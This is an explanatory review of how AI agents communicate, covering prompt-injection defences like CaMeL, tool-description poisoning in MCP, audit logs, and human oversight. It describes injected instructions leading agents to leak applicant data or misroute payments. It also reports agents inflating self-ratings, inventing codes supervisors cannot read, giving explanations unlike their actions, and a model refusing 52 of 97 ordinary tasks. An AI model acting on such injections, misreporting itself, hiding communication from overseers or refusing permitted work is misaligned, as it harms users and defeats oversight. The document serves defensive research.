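Willison proposed in 2023 splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a working system based on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's parts. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model, which has no tools, returns values of a type that the program declares. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

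For the flight change, the program might be:

```python
reply = ask_airline(booking="K7Q2MD", new_date="2027-05-04")
quote = read_untrusted(reply, Quote)   # date, extra_usd_cents, quote_id
if quote.date == "2027-05-04" and quote.extra_usd_cents <= 12000:
    accept_quote(quote.quote_id)
else:
    ask_traveller(quote.extra_usd_cents)
```

The planning model writes the program before the airline replies, and never sees the reply. If the reply contains an order to send the passport number, only the reading model sees it, and that model can't send anything. The order can't add a step to the program, but it could still make the reading model return a wrong fare, which would affect whether the program accepts the quote or asks the traveller.

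A fixed program doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Suppose the traveller wants the itinerary sent to a hotel whose address is in the airline's reply. An injected instruction could replace the address, and the program would send the itinerary to a stranger. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy and allows or blocks the call.

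In the agents that Jacob and colleagues built, the acting model reads the values, so the types have to be narrow. CaMeL's planning model never reads the values, so a value can be a whole paragraph, but the planning model can't change its plan in response to that paragraph.

### Security and completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and with instructions planted in the data that tools return. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, and the attacker had changed them. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's text search counted the quotation as a successful attack.

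Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL's protection reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of other agents. But *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark and found that it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system.

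Garby and colleagues' reruns on the banking tasks help explain the gap. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5, but with them on, it completed only 18 with each model. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them. So separating planning from reading stopped nearly all the attacks, and the policies stopped the rest but nearly halved the number of completed runs.

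The separation itself can make agents less successful at their tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, turned the policies off and tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that an agent divides among four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from committing to a program too early, which left no way to add a step when a result showed that the task needed one.

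Typed outputs make this kind of planning easier. The planning model has to write code that handles a result before seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full schema for every tool's output. An airline that publishes its reply schema has already done this work.

### When one protected agent briefs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and the protection can fail when that agent puts what it has read into a prose instruction to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show this with three agents, each running CaMeL. The first fetches job applicants' details from a database, the second summarises them, and the third sends the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted a command in the database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the second put the summary into its instruction to the third. The third agent treated the whole instruction as coming from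 its user, so its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The remedy is to split the message between agents into two parts and have the interpreter enforce the split. The first part is a prose instruction that is not allowed to depend on any tool's output. The second is a set of named variables that the receiving agent's program can use but its planning model can't read.

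In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the split message. The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, and all of the successful ones used this route. On the maintenance tasks, the split lowered performance by a further 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

The split suits agents that one company runs. But the airline can't check whether the traveller's software kept a stranger's text out of the instruction, so it should treat the whole request as untrusted.

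Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks values. For example, it could treat a text as trusted even after an untrusted value was inserted into it. Their agent, Randori, runs on an interpreter whose security properties they proved in Lean. Randori tests and corrects its program using simulated tools, so real data can't influence the corrections. The program can also explicitly mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on a task that told the agent to follow whatever payment instructions a file contained.

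CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. The check can reject a program that omits a required approval and return the faulty path to the planning model for repair, before the agent makes any tool calls.

### Converting a stranger's prose into fields

A program written in advance suits a negotiation less well than a flight change, because each offer in a negotiation depends on the last. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) therefore let the user's agent keep talking, but have a separate model convert each message from the other side into fields such as price per night or star rating. Ordinary code then deletes any field or value that the schema doesn't permit. The schema has no field for a general message, and names become labels such as `hotel_1`, so a hotel can't hide an instruction in its name.

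A second filter limits the user data the agent receives, so the agent can't send the withheld details to anyone. For instance, the filter can replace a home address with "the Paris area" or leave out a passport number.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested both filters with 864 attacks on travel, housing and insurance tasks. With GPT-5, the attacks' success rate fell from 60% to 3% for attempts to manipulate the agent and from 84% to 10% for attempts to extract private data, and the quality of the completed tasks did not drop. The traveller can therefore have most of the protection of a typed interface while the airline keeps writing prose. However, the conversion still discards anything that has no field, including the advice about the extra hour, and the airline gets no error when this happens.

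### Instructions that come with the interface

The planning model has to read each typed tool's prose description. CaMeL's guarantee assumes that these descriptions are trustworthy. If an untrusted party wrote one, it can contain instructions that reach the planning model before the tool returns any data.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, which first appeared in February 2026, compares how MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP handle such risks. It follows a risk-assessment guide from NIST, the American standards agency, and lists twelve weaknesses that arise when setting up, running or updating an agent. The researchers rated each weakness in each protocol from 1 to 3 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the two ratings and counted a product of 6 or 9 as high risk. They based the ratings on specifications and their own judgement because they had little data on real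 incidents.

MCP and Agora did worst, with high overall risk in operation and during updates. A2A was in the middle. ANP did best at set-up because it ties each agent's identity to cryptographic keys, but no protocol was low-risk at every stage.

In MCP, an agent may choose a tool by its name and description, so a misleading description can attract calls meant for another tool. In one test, a genuine and a hostile payment server each offered a tool with the same name. When the hostile server added reassuring phrases to its description and the software chose the tool whose description best matched the task, all 100 payments went to the hostile server. When the two descriptions were identical and the software chose at random, 52 did. The 100 payments amount to one result repeated, because the same rule always makes the same choice between the same descriptions. The test still shows that valid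 arguments don't help if they go to the wrong server.

Agora's protocol documents carry a greater risk, because a model may read a stranger's document and write code from it. The document's hash doesn't show who wrote the text or whether it is harmless. Agora doesn't require a signature, which would identify the author, but a dishonest author could sign a harmful document too. Agents may also accept an old document with a known fault.

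The rule about free text therefore has to cover the schema as well as the messages. The traveller's software company could review the airline's definitions, store the approved text, and give the planning model only that version. It would have to do this again whenever the airline changed a description. An agent that deals with a new airline every day can't wait for a review, so it would have to do without unfamiliar tools or accept the risk of using unreviewed descriptions.

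### Models that resist on their own

Those who favour natural-language interfaces can argue that models are learning to ignore injected instructions, which would make these defences unnecessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs without CaMeL, in which each model faced 949 attacks, provide some good evidence for this.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% |
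| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% |

In this test, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks without improving protection. A company using that model could reasonably question whether CaMeL is worth adopting.

But the attacks in this benchmark didn't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model. The models' low rates may also have different causes. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the planted instructions. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and the same caution may have blocked some attacks.

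An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If attempts were independent and each succeeded at Fable 5's rate of 1.5%, an attacker would have a 78% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that ignores an instruction once will probably ignore the same wording again, but an attacker can change the wording.

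Filters that screen text for injected instructions have a similar weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that these filters make attacks harder, but the filters can't guarantee to catch every injection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer from screenshots, and adds a check in which other models look for manipulated pages. The check could not reliably distinguish fake cookie notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks, and it raised token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

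Developers can also combine training with typed interfaces. A traveller's agent could run on a model trained to resist injected instructions and still withhold the passport number from the component that reads the airline's reply.

### False values of the right type

None of these defences can check whether a quoted fare is true. Suppose the seat on 4 May costs $95 extra. The airline's agent can see from the request that the traveller will pay up to $120, so it could quote $119. CaMeL's program would accept that quote because it is a valid number within the limit.

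Jacob and colleagues exclude deception of this kind from their guarantee. Their shopping agent uses the median review score, which a single dishonest review can hardly move when there are many reviews. But a traveller who already holds a ticket usually has only one airline to ask. The agent can instead keep the $120 limit to itself, ask for a quote, and compare it with the fare on the airline's public website before it authorises the payment.

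An accidental error can do similar damage. In the maintenance tests, some agents couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the calling agent's program continued as if it had the right data. An airline's agent that finds no seat on 4 May might likewise quote for 5 May. The program above compares the dates, so it would catch this, but only if the reading model copies the date from the airline's reply and not from the traveller's request.

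## Which interface is easier for people to supervise?

Suppose a travel agency's customer set a limit of $120 for a flight change but was charged $129. To find out why, an employee has to read what the agents told each other in the log. If the charge was a mistake, the employee also has to check whether other customers were affected. The agency makes forty changes a day with this airline, so software has to do most of that checking. The employee also needs to know who asked for the change and where the $129 came from, since the agents' messages may be wrong about either.

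### Reading one exchange

With a natural-language interface, the log entry for the airline's reply might read:

> 10:02. I've moved booking K7Q2MD to 4 May for $129 extra. There was a seat for $98, but its connection was only fifty minutes and the traveller needs ninety. I took the $120 limit to exclude taxes, so the change is within it.

With a typed interface, it might be:

```json
{"time": "10:02", "task": "task-58", "action": "change_booking",
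 "booking": "K7Q2MD", "new_date": "2027-05-04",
 "limit_usd_cents": 12000, "charged_usd_cents": 12900,
 "approval_id": null}
```

Anyone who reads English can answer the customer's question from the prose, which shows that the airline's agent misread the limit and had a good reason to pass over the cheaper seat. The typed entry clearly shows that the charge exceeded the limit and that nobody approved it, but not why this happened. The designer could add a field with codes such as `connection_too_short`, but the codes would cover only reasons that somebody foresaw.

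However, the agent's explanation may not match what it did. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied pairs of agents that influenced each other's decisions, and found that their statements about who was responsible had little relation to how they had compromised. The employee can check the airline's search results for a $98 seat with a short connection, but can't confirm that the agent rejected it for that reason. Putting the explanation in a typed `reason` field wouldn't make it more reliable.

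Prose logs are also long. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in the verbose logs of an agent that operates a computer. They could also trust a result too much when the overall process looked reasonable. A new interface built for the study helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate. An employee with a tidier log might therefore approve a wrong booking sooner and more confidently.

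The participants in that research wanted an overview with details available on request. A mixed log can provide this by recording the amounts and the approval in typed fields and attaching the agent's own message, which a supervisor can read when a number looks wrong. Companies seem willing to store that much. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, developers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Solo.io reported that customers require complete logs, whereas operators of ordinary cloud software usually keep a sample. The developers found it harder to work out how a log should capture why an agent acted.

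### Checking many exchanges

With typed entries, the employee can find every unapproved overcharge with one database query:

```sql
SELECT task, limit_usd_cents, charged_usd_cents
FROM agent_log
WHERE action = 'change_booking'
  AND charged_usd_cents > limit_usd_cents
  AND approval_id IS NULL;
```

A text search of the prose log for "above the limit" would miss the customer's booking, because the airline's agent wrote that the charge was within the limit. A language model could read every message and compare the numbers, but this would cost more, and the model might make the same mistake about taxes.

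The query is reliable only if the fields are accurate. If the airline's agent had filled in the limit itself, it might have added $14 for taxes and written 13400, and the query would have found nothing. The traveller's software should therefore supply the limit, and the payment system should supply the charge.

Fields also make missing information easier to detect. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blocked, delayed or damaged messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The rate depended heavily on the kind of damage.

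| Damage to the message | Failures with no immediate sign |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request for work never delivered | 2.3% |
| Evidence never delivered, or too late | 0% |

In one run, a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence. It was still readable, and the agent responsible for checking it accepted it. A schema that required those three fields would have rejected the message without using a model. If the message is prose, a program may be unable to detect that a paragraph is missing. A schema helps much less with altered content, but software can catch alterations by comparing the message sent with the message received.

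The researchers chose how often to cause each kind of damage, so the 20.7% isn't an estimate of how often failures go unnoticed in ordinary use. They also didn't compare typed messages with prose.

### How well models find faults

It usually takes a person or a model to find a fault that depends on meaning. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested how well ten kinds of fault could be detected in 275 records from five multi-agent systems. A reference run for comparison raised scores by up to 55 points when an agent's context had overflowed, and helped with some delays and misdirected messages. It did not help with faults that required a judgement about meaning or policy, such as an agent bypassing a safety rule.

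In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models 220 records of failed runs and asked them to identify the agent responsible and the step at which failure became inevitable. With the full record, the standard method identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. These figures fell to 54% and 17% when the models could read only what the agents had written, without the instructions and other information the agents had received. Letting a model rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

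These models were told that the run had failed and given the correct answer, information a live monitor wouldn't have. They also date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better. But the difference between full and partial records matters for the flight change, because A2A hides the airline agent's instructions and context from other companies. The agency therefore has to investigate with a partial record even if it keeps every message. Typed messages don't solve this, but a field for the airline's interpretation of the limit would at least reveal the misreading about taxes.

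Noticing a fault isn't enough if nobody acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs and found that in most of them the record contained evidence that could have stopped the failure. In a third of the runs, an agent or another part of the system detected a fault, but the response never removed the bad information. The sample makes detection look worse than it is, because it excludes runs saved by a successful correction. Still, an alert about the $129 is much more useful if it holds the payment than if it only adds a line to a log.

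Automatic labels can mislead supervisors too. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents maths problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results, so the researchers knew exactly what each agent had received. Across eight models, three measures disagreed systematically: whether the final answer was right, whether the agent visibly rechecked the calculator, and whether the error spread. A log field such as `price_checked: true` could have the same problem. The agent may have written that it would check the price without doing so, or its check may have missed an error.

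### Who asked, and where the number came from

The agency's log contains a request from the traveller's agent, but the employee also needs to know which person authorised it. Neither a sentence such as "I'm acting for the passenger" nor a typed field with the passenger's name proves this, because a model can write either. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) argues that an agent needs cryptographic proof of the organisation it represents and of what it may do for the current task. A2A 1.0 requires a check that the agent is authorised to perform each operation, but this doesn't establish which person the request came from.

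Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this problem with its assistant, Buzz, as Eon's Rachel Neriya Schifter describes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published in August 2026. Buzz answers questions about a company's cloud systems, customers and support cases by passing each question to a specialist agent. About twenty specialists run in the same service, but three had to run separately, and Eon connected those three through A2A.

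The right answer could depend on who was asking, because two teams may, for example, define an "active customer" differently. If a question reaches a remote agent without the asker's identity, the agent answers for a generic service account. Eon therefore put the user's identity inside `context_id`, a field that A2A provides for grouping related tasks. The remote agent extracts the identity and reads the data with that user's permissions. This works because Eon controls both ends, whereas an outside company's agent, such as an airline's, would have no reason to look for a user's identity in that field.

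The protocol also didn't carry enough information for a second person to check an answer. If Buzz replies that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague who reads only that sentence can't tell which tasks it counted or how recent the data are. Eon wrote an A2A extension that attaches the query, the data's source and age, and any caveats. Another company's software can't interpret the extension unless a developer has added support for it, and Schifter would like a public registry that explains what each extension means.

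This is one company's description of its own system, and it contains no measurements of how often these gaps caused errors. Eon was also still using version 0.3 of A2A, though Schifter reports that version 1.0 has no dedicated place for the asker's identity either. Eon would choose A2A again because a customer can now connect an agent to Buzz without Eon changing any code.

For the flight change, a provenance record could accompany the price:

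```json
{"record": "prov-004", "parent": "prov-003",
 "asked_by": "customer-311", "authorised_by": "consent-77",
 "extra_usd_cents": 12900,
 "source": "airline fare system, quote Q-4402",
 "retrieved_at": "2027-04-20T10:01:48Z",
 "verification": "tool_verified"}
```

Microsoft's documentation describes a similar chain, in which each record identifies the one before it. The employee could follow the `parent` fields from the charge back to the customer's request. In Prakash's LDP, the last field takes one of five values, which show whether a result is unverified or was verified by the agent itself, another agent, a tool or a person.

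MCP's July version makes it easier to connect such records. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to monitoring agents, the version standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, so one trace can cover a tool call and everything the server then calls. The airline would still have to share its part of the trace.

Prose could contain the same facts, but software couldn't follow the chain reliably. Typed fields are clearly better for this, provided that ordinary software fills them in. If the airline's model writes `tool_verified` itself, the employee still doesn't know whether a tool verified anything.

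### Agents that rate themselves

A supervisor may also have to decide which agent gets the work. Buzz chooses among remote agents based partly on how they describe their own skills, and Prakash tested what can happen when agents exaggerate.

The main experiment simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45. The software assigned 100 tasks at random, 100 to the agent with the highest self-reported score, and 100 by "attested" quality, a score that a trusted outsider has verified. A smaller test used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences and claimed to be the best of the three. Sonnet graded the answers to ten tasks.

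| How the software chose an agent | Average quality in the simulation | Grade in the Claude test (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| By self-reported quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| By attested quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

Self-reports did worse than chance because the three dishonest agents had the highest scores and got every task. Let cᵢ be the quality that agent i claims and qᵢ its true quality. The software picks the agent k with the highest claim, which is worse on average than a random choice from n agents when

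q_k < (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

Exaggeration is harmless if the best agent still makes the highest claim. Prakash varied the number of agents, the share that lied and the size of the lies. Self-reports did worse than chance in 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly when at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a moderate or large amount.

Attested quality scored 0.95 because the simulation gave the software each agent's true quality. Real certificates would contain errors and go out of date. In the Claude test, attested quality did no better than a random choice, and Sonnet graded its own answers whenever the software chose it. Ten tasks are too few to conclude much from a difference of 0.4 points. The experiment shows that self-reported scores can backfire, but not how well real attestation would work. No organisation yet issues these certificates for LDP.

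A score of 0.95 in a typed field is as easy to inflate as the sentence "I'm excellent at flight changes", and it may look more trustworthy. LDP also has a label for quality scores that the system has measured in recent use, but Prakash did not test that label. The agency could calculate such a score from its own typed logs, such as the share of an airline's final charges that matched the quote.

### Text that people can't read

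Prose helps a supervisor only as long as the agents keep writing it in a way people understand. *GlossoGen* simulated an emergency in which one agent could see a sick alien and another had the instructions for treating it. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 played this game in 120 runs, with a limit of either 150 or 2,000 characters per round. In half the runs, the agents could also discuss their performance between rounds, with no length limit.

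The agents kept writing English when they had 2,000 characters, but often invented codes when they had 150 characters and the chance to discuss. In a relatively successful run, GPT-5.4 wrote `@L12gA` to request a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for twelve seconds, starting on the left. In a run that mostly failed, it wrote "steady tone all6 from left 12g" for the same procedure.

The researchers measured how closely the messages resembled English by using an older language model to calculate their perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. Perplexity averaged about 320 with the loose limit and no discussion, and 1,700 with the tight limit and discussion. Ordinary abbreviations or a booking code would also raise it, and the researchers didn't ask people to decode the messages. But a reader who found `@L12gA` in a log would have little chance of understanding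 it.

The code has fixed positions for details such as the duration, like a typed message with an unpublished schema. A typed interface has an advantage here because a field called `duration_seconds` is almost as compact and the schema defines it. Supervisors who prefer prose can allow longer messages, and they should keep records of the discussions in which agents define their abbreviations.

An employee could also ask a model to translate a message that is hard to read, but would then depend on its translation. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) had models compress text into abbreviations, symbols and fragments of several languages. The compressed text was much harder for people to read, but other models could interpret it without extra training.

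### Passing activations instead of text

Some researchers would have agents stop using text with each other altogether. While it works, a language model represents information as activations, long lists of numbers inside the model. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that turning these into words loses information. If h₁ and h₂ are two internal states and f converts a state into text, it is possible that

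f(h₁) = f(h₂) even though h₁ ≠ h₂

The receiver then can't tell which state the sender was in. They expect such errors to accumulate over many exchanges and agents to drift from what they originally agreed. They also point out that training models to predict the next word doesn't teach them to keep to a role or coordinate with other agents.

The flight change illustrates the first point well, since an agent that thinks the $120 includes taxes and one that thinks it doesn't could both write "at most $120 extra". But a typed field can settle that question without transmitting the rest of the agent's state, most of which the airline doesn't need and some of which may be private. The argument also has no experiment behind it, so it doesn't show how much harm the lost information does. Zhou, Feng and colleagues accept that natural language makes agents easier for people to interpret and oversee.

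Working systems already pass activations between models. StateBridge converts the sender's activations into a form that the receiver can take as input. LatentMAS shares the sender's stored working memory, including its key-value cache, the numbers a model keeps from text it has already processed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, adapted both methods and compared them with text. Three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, first answered each question alone, and then each could revise its answer after a message from another. These are the results on medical exam questions:

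| What the receiver got | Wrong answers corrected when the sender was right | Right answers kept when the sender was wrong | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.9% | 98.3% | 70.3% |
| The sender's full text | 80.2% | 42.2% | 70.9% |
| StateBridge | 54.3% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| LatentMAS | 69.8% | 32.8% | 69.9% |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same in every row, but the receivers behaved very differently. Receivers given text corrected most of their mistakes but also abandoned most of their right answers when the sender was wrong. Those given StateBridge changed fewer answers of either kind. With this model, neither activation method beat text by more than about 0.2 points overall on any of the study's four sets of questions. With the larger Qwen3-8B, tested on two of those sets, the biggest lead was about 0.7 points, for StateBridge on the medical questions. These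 results offer little reason to give up readable messages for accuracy. Much larger models might gain more, and supporters also want activations because activations can carry more information than words.

Li and colleagues could evaluate these messages without decoding them, by measuring how they changed the receivers' answers. A developer can use that method to compare systems over hundreds of questions, but the agency's employee couldn't use it to find out what the airline's agent had been told about one customer's limit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that a third party can no longer read an exchange of this kind. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents send each other intermediate messages as activations and use natural language wherever people need to oversee the result. But the $120 limit was misread in an intermediate message,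 so the employee would see the $129 charge without the exchange that led to it.

Activations are also impractical between companies for now. The sender's operator has to extract numbers from inside one model, and the receiver's operator has to insert them into another, which an ordinary text interface doesn't allow. The travel agency and the airline would both need that access to their own models, and a way to convert activations from one model to the other if the models differed. This is easier to arrange inside one company. The agents could log a text summary of each exchange, but the employee would have no simple way to check that the summary matched what the activations had conveyed.
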